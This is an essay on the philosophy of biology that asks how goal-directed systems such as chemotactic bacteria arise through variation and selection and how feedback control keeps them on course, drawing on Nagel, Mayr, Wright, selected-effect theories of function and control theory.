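# How goal-directed systems arise by selection and persist by control, and whether explaining them requires top-down causes

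## Two questions about a goal-directed system: how it arose and what keeps it going

Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to reach or keep a certain state from many starting points and after disturbances. Philosophers have long discussed it as teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end. Migrating birds, growing embryos and homing torpedoes all show it, as does the human body when it keeps its temperature steady. One of the simplest living examples is the bacterium *Escherichia coli* swimming toward sugar.

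Auletta (2011) explains in *Teleonomy* that the bacterium cannot pick a direction to swim in, and that it cannot swim straight for more than a few seconds because the jostling of the fluid around it knocks it off course. It still reaches the sugar by alternating straight runs with tumbles that leave it pointing in a new direction. During a run, it compares the sugar concentration over the past second with the concentration over the three seconds before that. It keeps swimming if the concentration is rising and tumbles at once if the concentration is falling. Runs toward the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, so over many runs the cell drifts toward the sugar.

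We can ask how cells that swim toward sugar arose, and what keeps a particular cell on course right now. The usual answer to the first question is random variation and selection. Some ancestral cells happened to tumble less when the sugar level was rising, so they ate better and left more descendants. The usual answer to the second is feedback control, a loop that measures the gap between the present state and a reference state and acts to reduce it.

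How a goal-directed system arose and what keeps it going need separate explanations. The biologist Daniel McShea writes on Duke University's *Teleology* page, "Natural selection does not direct the bacterium while it is swimming." If an experimenter moves the sugar to the other side of the dish, the cell changes course within seconds, without any births or deaths. But a complete diagram of the cell's sensors and motors would not explain why the world contains cells built that way instead of cells that tumble at random.

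Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds this division already in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* of 1790, as two nested problems: how physical law could allow intricate structures to emerge, and how some of those structures, the living ones, come to behave as though they had goals. Kant thought there would never be a Newton for a blade of grass. McShea replies that Darwin was that Newton, but only for the origin of such systems. The modern account of their behavior dates from 1943, when Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, founders of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), argued that purposive behavior is behavior controlled by negative feedback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) cites the molecular biologist Jacques Monod for the combined view that feedback mechanisms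 account for what organisms do and natural selection accounts for organisms having those mechanisms.

### Persistence and plasticity

Asking either question requires a way to tell which systems are goal-directed. Gerd Sommerhoff, a theorist of biology, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed two signs that an observer can check from outside. A system has plasticity if it can reach its goal from several starting points and by different routes. It has persistence if it compensates when something pushes it off course and continues toward the goal.

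*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* retells Sommerhoff's example of plasticity. A rat learns to walk through a maze to a food box. If the maze is then flooded, the rat swims from the entrance to the food. Swimming and walking use quite different movements, so the rat learned more than a chain of muscle contractions.

Nagel's example of persistence is the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 percent. The kidneys excrete more water after a person drinks a liter and less after heavy sweating. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this a textbook example of a goal-directed process.

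Both marks concern behavior only. This is useful, because a definition that mentioned selection or feedback would settle one of the two questions in advance. But the marks also apply to too many things. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns after a nudge, yet few people would say that it has a goal. Nagel wanted to exclude cases that follow from simple physical law, so he borrowed a third requirement from Sommerhoff, "orthogonality", which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the variables that compensate for one another must be able to vary independently. This excludes the marble, because its distance from the bottom fixes the force that brings it back. In the body, by contrast, a liter of water does not by itself fix what the kidneys will do, since diseased kidneys respond to it differently.

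Nagel assumed that goal-directedness is an objective property and that people can already recognize most instances of it. Okasha is less sure, partly because biologists seldom use the term in their general literature. People may instead be projecting goals onto nature, as they see faces in clouds. Persistence and plasticity are less open to this doubt because they describe how a system behaves when tested, whatever we call them.

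### Goals and functions

Goals differ from functions. Any part or trait can have a function, but only activities and processes, and the organisms that carry them out, can have goals. A stag's antlers can have a function, for example, but as Okasha points out, they cannot have a goal. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate, that is also the swallow's goal in flying south. Functions do not always transfer to the whole animal in this way.

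For many behaviors, the goal and the function are the same. A bird's courtship dance, for example, has attracting a mate as both. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright argued that the two can also differ, using the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with lamps can show that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha says the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but agrees that a behavior can aim at one thing because that thing usually accompanies another, which provides the advantage.

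Wright also allowed for cases in which the function is a further consequence of reaching the goal. Okasha doubts that these cases show a difference between function and goal. If a behavior brings about the goal, and the goal brings about some benefit, then reaching the goal improves survival just as much as the benefit does, so the goal itself could count as the function.

The two questions have different answers for the plankton. Their control system tracks light from hour to hour, but past selection probably favored the behavior because it helped them escape predators. Philosophers call an effect that explains past selection in this way a selected-effect function. An experimenter with a lamp could presumably lead the plankton to a depth where the light is right but predators are plentiful.

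### Mayr's causes and Mayr's teleonomy

Biologists know a similar distinction from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who in 1961 separated proximate causes, which act on an individual during its life, from ultimate causes, which lie in the history of its lineage. His example was a warbler that left New Hampshire for the south on the night of August 25. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air that passed over that day. The ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects and would starve in a northern winter, and that selection had given them a genetic constitution that responds to those cues.

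An origin explanation is an account of how a goal-directed system or a function first came to exist. A maintenance explanation is an account of how an existing goal-directed system keeps pursuing its goal and keeps itself going. For the warbler, these match Mayr's ultimate and proximate causes fairly well, but in general the two distinctions do not line up. The growth of the bird's brain in the egg is a proximate matter for Mayr because it happens within one life, yet it is also how this bird's means of navigation came to exist. Similarly, an animal can acquire a new goal-directed habit within its lifetime by trial and error, keeping the variants that work. Ultimate causes include the selection that goes on removing defective variants long after a trait has spread, which does not explain how the trait first appeared. Many proximate causes also do nothing to keep a system on course. The cold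 air set the warbler off, but it did not bring the bird back to its heading when a crosswind pushed it aside. A thermostat has an origin and a way of working, but it has no ultimate cause in Mayr's sense because it has no lineage under natural selection.

Mayr also adopted the word "teleonomy", which Colin Pittendrigh had coined in 1958 so that biologists could describe end-directed behavior without seeming to endorse Aristotle's final causes. In 1974 Mayr defined a teleonomic process more narrowly, as one that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program" (quoted in Nahas). The program is chiefly a set of instructions in DNA. Mayr called it closed if experience cannot alter it and open if learning can.

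The worry about goals has always been that a future state seems to act on the present. A program removes that worry because it exists before the process starts. It also connects the two questions because, in Nahas's summary, natural selection writes the program over the generations and each organism reads it as it develops.

Nagel objected that the knee reflex runs on a program but intuitively has no goal, and that the notion of an open program is obscure. He also objected that nobody sees the program when judging that a process is goal-directed, so the judgment must rest on something else. Okasha rightly rejects this last objection, since how people recognize a thing is a separate matter from what makes it that thing. The program has a more serious problem as an explanation of what keeps a goal-directed process going. Mayr thought that negative feedback only makes such a process more precise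 and is not its essence. But a list of instructions that took no account of results would keep a bacterium swimming straight ahead after the fluid had turned it the wrong way. If persistence is a mark of goal-directedness, the explanation must include some sensitivity to error, which the word "program" does not imply.

Mayr's teleonomic processes really do have end points, but the meaning of "teleonomy" has since drifted. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, report a common usage in which teleology means actually having a goal and teleonomy means acting as if one had a goal.

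### Wright's formula and its two readings

The paper in which Wright discussed the plankton is better known for a definition of function. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, to say that the function of X is Z means two things:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The heart passes both tests when Z is pumping. Noses fail when Z is holding up spectacles, because spectacles do rest on noses, but that is not why people have noses. The formula therefore separates a function from a lucky benefit, which many earlier definitions could not do.

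Most of the trouble comes from the words "is there because". One can take X as a type of organ and apply the formula across generations. People have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept those ancestors alive to have offspring. This is the selected-effect theory of function. It gives an origin explanation, based on pumping that took place long ago in other bodies.

One can also apply the formula to a single living body, with X as its heart. This heart is there tonight because it has been pumping all day. The blood it moves carries oxygen and nutrients to every tissue, including the heart muscle, and if the pumping stopped, the heart would soon die with the rest of the body. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) build their theory of function on this pattern. They ground a part's function in the present organization of a self-maintaining system, and they argue that this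 organization explains why the part exists. This maintenance explanation does not cover how hearts began, because the system has to be running before it can sustain any of its parts.

Without some restriction, the formula admits absurd cases. In an example the philosopher Christopher Boorse gave in 1976, a laboratory hose springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before they can mend it. The leak is there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak, yet nobody would say that releasing gas is the leak's function. The leak does not belong to the kind of network that Mossio and colleagues require, in which each part depends on others and helps to maintain them.

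The two readings have also led to inconsistent terminology. In philosophy of biology, an "etiological" explanation explains why something is there by what it does. That description fits both readings, but most writers reserve the word for selection across generations. Van Hateren (2017), in *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, treats "etiological" and "selected effects" as two names for one family of theories, and El-Hani and Nunes Neto (2009), in *Function in Biology*, contrast etiological perspectives with organizational ones. Mossio and colleagues, however, present their organizational account as including the etiological perspective. In another usage, "etiological" refers only to whatever sustains a thing, and the account of how it first emerged is called "genetical", in the sense of genesis rather than genes. When "etiological" appears without explanation, readers therefore have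 to check whether the author means origin or maintenance.

### Three claims about goals that act from the top down

Both kinds of explanation mention an effect or a goal, but every event in the bacterium's swim consists of molecules acting on other molecules. This raises the question of whether the goal itself does anything. People who hold that goals act "from the top down" may mean any of three claims, which a thermostat with its dial at 20 degrees can illustrate separately. The dial fixes the set point, the reference state toward which a control loop drives the system. The set point is present in the thermostat now, not in the future. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* describes a goal as a piece of information embodied in a system and gives a thermostat's set point as an example.

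A thermostat's control loop works the same way whoever set the dial. In *A Paradigm Shift in Biology?* (2010), Auletta argues that a thermostat has no goal of its own and that the goal exists only in the people who built it, but this objection is about where the set point came from.

The weakest claim, goal-level explanation, is that describing the thermostat by its set point explains or predicts something useful, such as that the room will be near 20 degrees tonight even if someone briefly opens a window. Bourrat and Barron defend a claim of this strength for organisms. They argue that explanations by goals can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, but risk leaving out critical details.

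Goal-level causation is the claim that changing the goal variable changes the behavior. If turning the dial from 20 to 23 makes the furnace run longer, the set point is a cause of what the furnace does. This claim rests on the interventionist view of causation, on which a factor is a cause if manipulating it, in some background circumstances, would change the effect. *Causal Explanation from a Conceptual Engineering Perspective* applies that test to higher-level factors such as stressful life events, which make a difference to depression.

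The strongest claim, irreducible downward causation, is that lower-level causes do not fully determine what the parts do. On this view, even a full account of the thermostat's metal, its currents and the air around it would not determine how its switch moves. *How causal is "circular causality"?* (Schmietendorf, 2026) describes downward causation as still contested when taken as a claim about what exists. The physicist George Ellis uses language that suggests the strongest claim. In a passage quoted in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014), he calls the goals of a feedback system "irreducible higher level variables". But in *Top-Down Causation by Information Control*, Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger (2007) also insist that goals work only through ordinary lower-level causes and break no conservation law. This makes it hard to tell whether they hold the strongest claim or are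 only using a stronger name for goal-level causation.

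## How variation and selection produce a system with a goal

The control loop that steers a bacterium can evolve in a population of cells that swim and tumble at random. Errors in copying DNA make a few cells different from their parents, and those cells pass the difference on to their daughters. Most of the changes do nothing or do harm, but one might happen to connect a sugar receptor to the motor, so that the cell tumbles a little less when the sugar level is rising. That cell corrects some deviations from its course, so it eats slightly better and leaves more descendants, most of which inherit the connection. After enough generations, nearly every cell has it.

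Biologists call such variation random in the sense that mutations do not arise because of what they will do for the organism, as Rama (2025) explains in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*. A shortage of sugar, for example, does not make sugar-seeking mutations more likely than other kinds. Mutations can still be more likely at some places in the genome than at others.

No later step depends on a future state either. The cell eats better because of where it is swimming, and it leaves more descendants because it has eaten. The connection is common today because it helped earlier cells, and it still helps only because the world has not changed much since. If sugar became poisonous tomorrow, the same loop would steer cells toward it and kill them. Van Hateren (2013), in *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, points out that adaptations fit the present environment because they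 raised fitness in earlier ones, and because some features of the environment stay roughly the same for many lifetimes.

### The arithmetic of a small advantage

Suppose that cells with the corrective loop leave 1.05 descendants for every 1.00 that other cells leave. If *p* is the share of cells with the loop, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) give the number of cells with it for each cell without it. These odds grow by a factor of 1.05 every generation, so after *t* generations

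odds(*t*) = odds(0) × 1.05^*t*.

At a share of 0.1% the odds are 1 to 999, and at 99.9% they are 999 to 1, so the odds must grow by a factor of 999 × 999, or 998,001. This takes ln(998,001)/ln(1.05), or about 283, generations. The loop reaches 1% of the population after about 47 generations and half of it after about 142. *E. coli* can divide every twenty minutes in a rich broth, so the whole takeover could happen within four days.

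This calculation leaves out chance, which is reasonable once the loop is fairly common. In a population of a million, 0.1% is a thousand cells. But a new mutation starts in a single cell, which may die before it divides. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher modelled this in 1922. In his model, the number of surviving offspring varies at random around an average *m*, and the chance of leaving none is e^−*m*. That chance is 35% for a cell with the loop and 37% for a cell without it, so the advantage makes almost no difference in the first generation.

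The new variant faces a similar risk in each following generation until it has enough copies to be safe. By J. B. S. Haldane's approximation, given in Charlesworth (2022), *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, a mutation with a small advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of surviving in the long run. A single new copy of the loop with a 5% advantage therefore has about a one in ten chance of surviving. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives a more general form, which divides 2*s* by the variance in the number of offspring, so the chance is lower where reproduction is more uneven.

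At these odds, the loop would have to arise independently about seven times to have an even chance of spreading. Chance therefore affects which useful variants spread, and Charlesworth notes that this is why populations under the same pressure may adapt through different mutations. Human populations, for example, have evolved resistance to malaria through several genetic changes.

### Building a loop from parts

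In the example, a single mutation produced the whole control loop. But a loop needs a sensor, a comparator that measures how far the sensor's reading is from a reference, and an effector that acts on the difference, and a single mutation is very unlikely to supply all three. Cumulative selection makes the combination far more likely, because each useful part spreads before the next one arises.

Suppose a second mutation improves the loop only in cells that already have the first, and occurs once in a million births. In a population of a million where only a thousand cells carry the first mutation, the second will occur in one of those cells about once in a thousand generations. Once selection has spread the first mutation to 99.9% of the population, this will happen about once per generation. If the second mutation gives a 5% advantage, each new occurrence has about a one in ten chance of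 lasting, so the spread of the first mutation cuts the typical wait for a lasting improvement from about ten thousand generations to about ten.

Selection can build a control loop in steps only if each step is useful when it occurs. A sensor connected to nothing doesn't help a cell, and selection cannot preserve it for use with a comparator that may evolve later. The account therefore depends on whether simpler loops are useful. The loop in *E. coli* is a good test because its comparator is quite elaborate. The enzyme CheR adds chemical tags to the receptors, and CheB removes them. The tags lag a few seconds behind the sugar level, so they serve as the cell's memory of earlier concentrations.

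Goldstein and Soyer (2008), in *Evolution of Taxis Responses in Virtual Bacteria*, simulated evolution starting before any loop existed. Each of their 1,000 virtual bacteria had a receptor, a motor and a few proteins that did not yet interact. In each generation, the bacteria started some distance from a source of stimulus and moved around a square world for 5,000 time steps. To fill each place in the next generation, the program picked five bacteria at random and copied the one that had encountered the most stimulus. One copy in ten received a random change in how strongly one protein acted on another.

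The bacteria soon evolved to gather at the source by swimming straight where there was little stimulus and tumbling more where there was a lot, which kept them in good places for longer. *E. coli* uses a different method. The evolved one requires a sensor and an effector but no memory, and two proteins were enough. A cell can therefore benefit from a loop that lacks a comparator like *E. coli*'s.

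Soyer and Goldstein (2011), in *Evolution of response dynamics underlying bacterial chemotaxis*, then asked whether small steps could lead from this simple response to the memory-based one in *E. coli*. They calculated how well different responses keep a cell near a moving patch of food. The simple response does better than the memory-based one when the cell's sensing is weak, but worse when sensing is strong. A mixture of the two does at least as well as either one at all sensing strengths, so a lineage could shift gradually from one to the other as its sensing improved. Selection would not favor a cell that acquired the memory first, while still tumbling more as food increased, because it would do worse than a cell with the simple response.

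This shows that a path exists in a simplified, one-dimensional model, but the ancestors of *E. coli* may not have taken it. In the earlier simulations, no population evolved memory that worked over a wide range of stimulus levels, as *E. coli*'s does. Five runs started with a pathway like *E. coli*'s and lost it, because the simple response worked better where stimulus was plentiful.

Living cells also provide evidence. Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, deleted genes from the *E. coli* loop and then selected the impaired strains for spreading through soft agar, in thirty rounds of up to 16 hours. Strains without CheR, which need another way to do the comparator's job, recovered to about half the spread of normal cells. An evolved strain could also drift along chemical gradients in liquid, apparently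 without the short-term memory that biologists had thought essential. Strains that lacked all their receptors, or the proteins that carry the signal to the motor, did not recover, nor did a strain that lacked both CheR and CheB.

These results fit the simulations well. A loop can work without its usual comparator, but not without a sensor or a connection to the effector. The results are weaker evidence about evolutionary history, because the impaired strains still had the rest of a system that selection had refined for a very long time.

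### Simulated organisms and goals of their own

In each of these cases, selection produced behavior that reaches a certain state from various starting points. It is less clear whether the evolved system has a goal of its own or whether observers only find it convenient to describe its behavior in terms of one. Two researchers who simulated evolution drew different conclusions about this.

*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) describes simulated organisms, called animats, that play a game like Tetris. An animat sits at the bottom of a small world and can move left or right as blocks fall toward it at a slant. In the easiest task, it has to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. Its brain has two sensors, two motors and at most four hidden elements between them, and each element is either on or off. The sensors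 register only what is overhead at that moment, so the animat has to combine at least two readings to tell which way a block is moving.

Each animat's genome specified the wiring of its brain, and brains in the first generation had no connections. Each animat faced 128 falling blocks. The program then drew the next 100 animats at random, with much better odds for high scorers, and mutated their genomes. The researchers ran 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations. The average final score was about 94%, and 13 populations produced animats that never made a mistake.

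In seven of those 13 perfect brains, signals ran only one way, from sensors to motors, except that single elements could feed back on themselves. In the other six, hidden elements also influenced one another. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, compares the two types to ask what it takes to have a goal. Both perfectly fit the description "tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones", which, she observes, is just the rule that the experimenter wrote into the world. Fitting that description does not imply that anything inside the animat corresponds to it. In a similar task, larger animats with ten hidden elements still carried only about 0.6 bits of information about the blocks beyond what their sensors showed.

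Albantakis argues that a system can have goals of its own only if it is a single thing with its own boundary. To decide whether a system qualifies, she uses integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness that includes a measure called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much cutting the system at its weakest point reduces the constraints its parts place on one another. It is zero if some part affects the rest without the rest affecting it. The one-way brains have a Φ of zero, so Albantakis regards them as a cascade of switches that an observer happens to group together. The other brains contain a small core with a Φ above zero, which she counts as a causally autonomous entity. In her view, this core meets one necessary condition for having goals, but the animats are still a long way from having goals of their own.

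Harder tasks favored the second type. When the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, all eight populations that scored above 90% had brains with an integrated core. Loops can store a memory using few elements, and the animats had few available. But Albantakis accepts that a one-way network with enough elements could do any such task.

If being goal-directed means showing persistence and plasticity, her criterion does not distinguish goal-directed systems from others. Two animats that catch the same blocks from the same starting positions are equally goal-directed by that definition, even if they are wired differently. Φ is relevant to a separate question, whether the goal has a single owner.

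*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that appealing to evolution to explain an organism's goals only moves the problem back a level. A learning machine that gets its reward function from an engineer also gets its standard of success from that engineer. *E. coli* has no programmer, so its goals may seem to be its own. But evolution has no goals, so it cannot be the agent from which an organism's goals ultimately come.

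van Hateren agrees that ordinary selection yields only "as if" goals. It is tempting to say that survival is the real goal of every organism, but he objects that this assumes that existing is better than not existing, and physical systems place no such value on themselves. He argues that a small addition to the process produces genuine goals. The addition is an internal estimate of the organism's own fitness, which controls how much random change takes place.

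In his model, a number *h* stands for an organism's heredity and another number *E* for the state of its environment, which drifts unpredictably. Fitness is highest when *h* equals *E* and falls as they move apart. Offspring differ from their parents by random steps in *h*, and λ is the typical size of a step. In ordinary evolution λ is fixed. In the extended version it depends on the organism's estimate of its fitness, *f̂*:

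λ = 2.0 × 1.8/(*f̂* + 0.1).

An organism that is doing well, with an estimate of 1.7, has offspring that differ from it by steps of about 2.0. For an organism that is doing badly, with an estimate of 0.5, the steps are about 6.0. The steps go in random directions because the organism has no information about which direction would help. Lineages still collect in good regions because they leave them more slowly than bad ones. The bacterium's tumbling works in a similar way, and van Hateren later cited it, along with the higher mutation rates of cells under stress, as circumstantial evidence for his theory.

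Van Hateren ran 100 competitions between a population with the adjustable λ and one with a fixed λ, using fixed values from 0.5 to 3.5. The adjustable population gained ground in every one, even when the fixed value was about 2, which suited the environment. The result was the same in 100 further competitions in which the estimate controlled variation in behavior within a lifetime. The main simulations gave organisms a perfect estimate of their fitness, but moderate errors made little difference.

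Van Hateren concludes that high fitness is a genuine goal for these organisms, because their own estimate of it steers what happens to them and their lineage. The simulations show that such a loop would be advantageous and could therefore evolve. They do not show that it turns an apparent goal into a genuine one, since that depends on his view of what a genuine goal is. On his view, an ordinary feedback circuit has no genuine goal, however well it corrects errors, because it only continues existing chains of causes, whereas a loop that steers randomness can start new ones. It is hard to see why starting new chains should matter so much to having a goal, as opposed to having some freedom in how to pursue it. In his 2017 paper, he also describes the internal estimate as a theoretical conjecture, without direct evidence that organisms contain it.

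### Functions as selected effects

A different way to connect selection with purpose is to leave inner estimates aside and look at history. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected-effect theory, which is the across-generations reading of Wright's formula. Rama quotes a compact version by the philosopher Marc Artiga. In slightly simpler words, a trait has the function of doing F if F was an effect of the trait and four conditions held in the past:

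- Offspring tended to resemble their parents.
- Some individuals had a trait that did F, and others did not.
- Those that had it reproduced more successfully.
- Doing F was part of the reason for their success.

The fourth condition rules out lucky benefits, such as a nose's support for spectacles, and side effects, such as the thumping sound a heart makes as it pumps blood. Every animal that inherited the pumping also inherited the sound, but the sound is not a function because only the pumping helped the animals' ancestors to reproduce.

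The theory also allows for malfunction. A malformed heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function comes from what the hearts of the animal's ancestors did. Likewise, the function of sperm cells is to fertilize eggs, even though most never do. The theory therefore has an advantage over accounts based only on present behavior. Those accounts could classify a mutated bacterium that swims away from sugar as a system whose goal is to avoid sugar, whereas the selected-effect theory can classify it as a sugar-seeking system that has broken.

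A structure can acquire a function of this kind without much refinement. In *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, Allen and Bekoff distinguish function from natural design, which also requires that selection has progressively modified a structure to do its job better. On their account, scratching fleas is one function of a dog's paws, but the paws are designed for it only if they are specially adapted to scratching. By this standard, the first crude link between a receptor and a motor could acquire a function within a few generations, but it would become a design only after a long series of improvements.

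### The first loop and the man from the swamp

Because this theory relies on history, it has trouble with the first cell that has a corrective loop. That cell steers toward sugar just as well as its descendants do. But none of its ancestors had the loop, so selection has not yet favored it, and on this theory the loop has no function, although an identical loop in a cell many generations later does.

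Defenders of the theory accept this result. They think a trait's function explains why the trait is there, but the first loop is there because of a copying error, and its usefulness is so far luck. According to Rama, Neander held in 1995 that functional explanations typically concern why a trait persists rather than how it first arose.

Rama is not satisfied with this division. Because a trait must already do something useful before selection can favor it, he proposes that function drives selection, not the reverse ("no selection without function"). He admits that his alternative is underdeveloped. The disagreement is partly about the word "function", since both sides accept that the first loop was useful and spread for that reason. But the case matters for explaining origins, because the first cell was already crudely goal-directed before selection had acted on its loop. Selection explains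 why such cells became common and how their loops improved, but explaining the first working version also requires mutation and the parts that were already present.

Swampman, from a thought experiment that the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987, is a more extreme case. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by chance turns it into an exact physical copy of Davidson, which walks off and behaves as he would. The copy's heart pumps blood, but because the copy has no ancestors, its heart has no function on the selected-effect theory.

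Van Hateren argues that only a system's present state affects what it does, so two systems in the same state will do the same things in the same surroundings, whatever their pasts. If functions are among the causes at work in an organism now, then Davidson and Swampman must have the same functions. He argues that appealing to DNA as a record of the past doesn't avoid this conclusion, because treating it as a record already assumes a biological function. His own theory ties functions to an organism's present internal estimate of its fitness, which Swampman would share with Davidson. He adds that we still need history to understand how such a mechanism could arise.

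Millikan replies that she is proposing a theory of what functions are, not an analysis of what people mean by the word. Chemists who identify water with H₂O need not respect every intuition about imaginary liquids, and she thinks biology likewise need not respect intuitions about imaginary men. Defenders can also point out that biologists often classify by descent. Many would say that a chance copy of a cow does not belong to the cow's species.

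These replies work if a function is a fact about why a trait exists. Van Hateren's objection applies only if a function must also be a present cause, which the selected-effect theory does not require. But the replies do not extend to goal-directedness. Swampman would sweat in the heat and shiver in the cold, and his kidneys would keep the water content of his blood steady. He would pass every test of persistence and plasticity on the day he appeared, so being goal-directed cannot require a history of selection. Selection matters because it explains why goal-directed systems are common, even though a chance event like a lightning strike almost never produces one.

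### What selection explains about an individual

Even for ordinary organisms, philosophers disagree about how much selection explains. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober compared selection to a test that admits children to a room only if they can read at a certain level. The test explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but only a child's own lessons and development explain why that particular child can. Similarly, Sober argued, selection explains why most cells in a population steer toward sugar but not why a particular cell does. That cell steers toward sugar because it inherited certain genes and grew normally.

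Neander replied in 1988 that the comparison leaves out cumulative selection. The school's test only sorts children who can already read, whereas natural selection also affects which variants turn up next. In the two-mutation example, the spread of the first mutation made the full combination about a thousand times more frequent among new cells. Without selection, there would probably have been no cells with the complete loop to sort. Selection therefore helps explain how complex adaptations come to exist, as well as how common they are.

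Sober answered in 1995 that this still does not explain the traits of an individual. Later defenders of his view add that a particular cell could not have had different parents, so if selection had gone another way, other cells would have existed in its place, rather than the same cell with a different way of swimming.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Neander is right that selection helps explain why any cells have such an intricate loop, because the arithmetic of waiting times shows that selection enormously shortens the wait for one to arise. But selection doesn't explain why this cell has the loop while its sister lacks it, and Sober is right about that. The two cells share the same history of selection, so the difference must come from something else, such as a new mutation in the sister.

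## How feedback keeps a system on its goal

Selection can give a bacterium a very good steering loop, but the surrounding fluid will still turn the cell the wrong way within a few seconds. To get back on course, the cell needs a mechanism that reacts to the error as it happens. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used this kind of reaction to define purposive behavior in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). The essay grew out of war work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

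When people lift a glass of water to their mouths, they choose the result, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that some machines also work toward a result. A target-seeking torpedo does, because signals from the target keep changing its course. They excluded clocks, whose hands move in an orderly way but have no final condition to reach, and guns, which people use to hit targets but whose working does not depend on hitting them. They reserved the word "teleological" for cases like the torpedo, in which the difference between the present state and the goal controls what the object does next.

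A snake striking at a frog is a harder case because the strike is too fast for signals from the eyes to reach the muscles in time to change it. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the strike as purposeful behavior without feedback, yet they also wrote that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback. These views are compatible because they required only signals from the goal "at some time", and the snake does see the frog before it strikes. The strike shows plasticity, since the snake can aim at frogs in many places. But it has no persistence once it is under way, so the snake misses if the frog jumps.

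### The arithmetic of correction

In a heated room, a thermometer is the loop's sensor, the comparator subtracts the thermometer's reading from the set point on the dial, and the furnace is the effector.

Suppose that cold weather would leave the room 10 degrees below the set point if the furnace stayed off. Call this disturbance *d*, and call the gap that remains once the furnace is running the error, *e*. Under proportional control, the furnace adds *K* degrees of warmth for each degree of error, so

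*e* = *d* − *Ke*, which gives *e* = *d*/(1 + *K*).

The number *K* is the gain of the loop. With a gain of 9, the 10-degree disturbance leaves an error of 1 degree. The furnace supplies 9 degrees of warmth only because the room is still 1 degree too cold. A gain of 99 would reduce the error to 0.1 degrees, but no finite gain would remove it.

A high gain is also dangerous if the loop responds late. Suppose the furnace can cool as well as heat, and its output each minute depends on the error one minute earlier. Without heating or cooling, the room is 10 degrees too cold. The furnace responds with 90 degrees of heating, which makes the room 80 degrees too hot. It then switches to 720 degrees of cooling, which would leave the room 730 degrees too cold. The loop would balance at an error of 1 degree, but it never settles there. Damping prevents these swings. If the furnace moves only a tenth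 of the way toward its new output each minute, it adds 9 degrees in the first minute and the error stays at 1 degree.

Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in a machine that steers toward a moving light and overshoots further with each turn. They compared it to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

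Integral control removes the error that proportional control leaves behind. The correction, *c*, keeps growing for as long as the room is too cold, at a rate proportional to the error:

d*c*/d*t* = *ke*, where *e* = *d* − *c*.

For a steady disturbance, the solution is *e* = *d* × exp(−*kt*). With *k* at 0.1 per minute, the 10-degree error falls to 3.7 degrees after ten minutes, 0.5 degrees after half an hour and about 0.02 degrees after an hour. For a steady disturbance of any size, the correction can stop changing only when the error is zero. By then the furnace is supplying the full 10 degrees, which it can do with no current error because the correction is a running total of past errors.

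Industrial controllers often combine proportional and integral control with derivative control, which responds to how fast the error is changing. Only the integral part corrects an error completely, as Quanta Magazine (2019) explains. A chemical system can also add up error over time. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* describes the usual method, in which the system's output controls how fast a cell makes a certain molecule, while the cell destroys that molecule at a constant rate. The amount of the molecule then records the accumulated error.

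Integral control does not remove the error if the disturbance keeps growing. If the weather cools the room by a further 0.2 degrees every minute, the correction must grow at the same rate. With *k* at 0.1, it grows that fast only while the room is 2 degrees too cold, so the error settles at 2 degrees. This lag is a defect when heating a room, but bacteria depend on a similar one to steer.

All these methods have to wait for an error before they can correct it, which is why Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, called regulation by error primitive and inferior. In their example, a cow's brain contains a center that increases heat production when the blood cools. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold before the blood cools, so the cow's temperature rises without falling first. The brain's error-driven center acts only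 as a reserve, but it is valuable because it responds to cool blood whatever the cause, whereas the skin can only warn of causes that it detects.

### How *E. coli* resets its sensor

*E. coli* is too small to measure a difference in sugar concentration between its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time. According to Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, it can do this across concentrations that differ by five orders of magnitude. A sensor with a fixed range would saturate at high concentrations and fail to respond at low ones. The cell avoids this by returning its sensor to the same resting activity after each change, much as our eyes adjust after we walk indoors.

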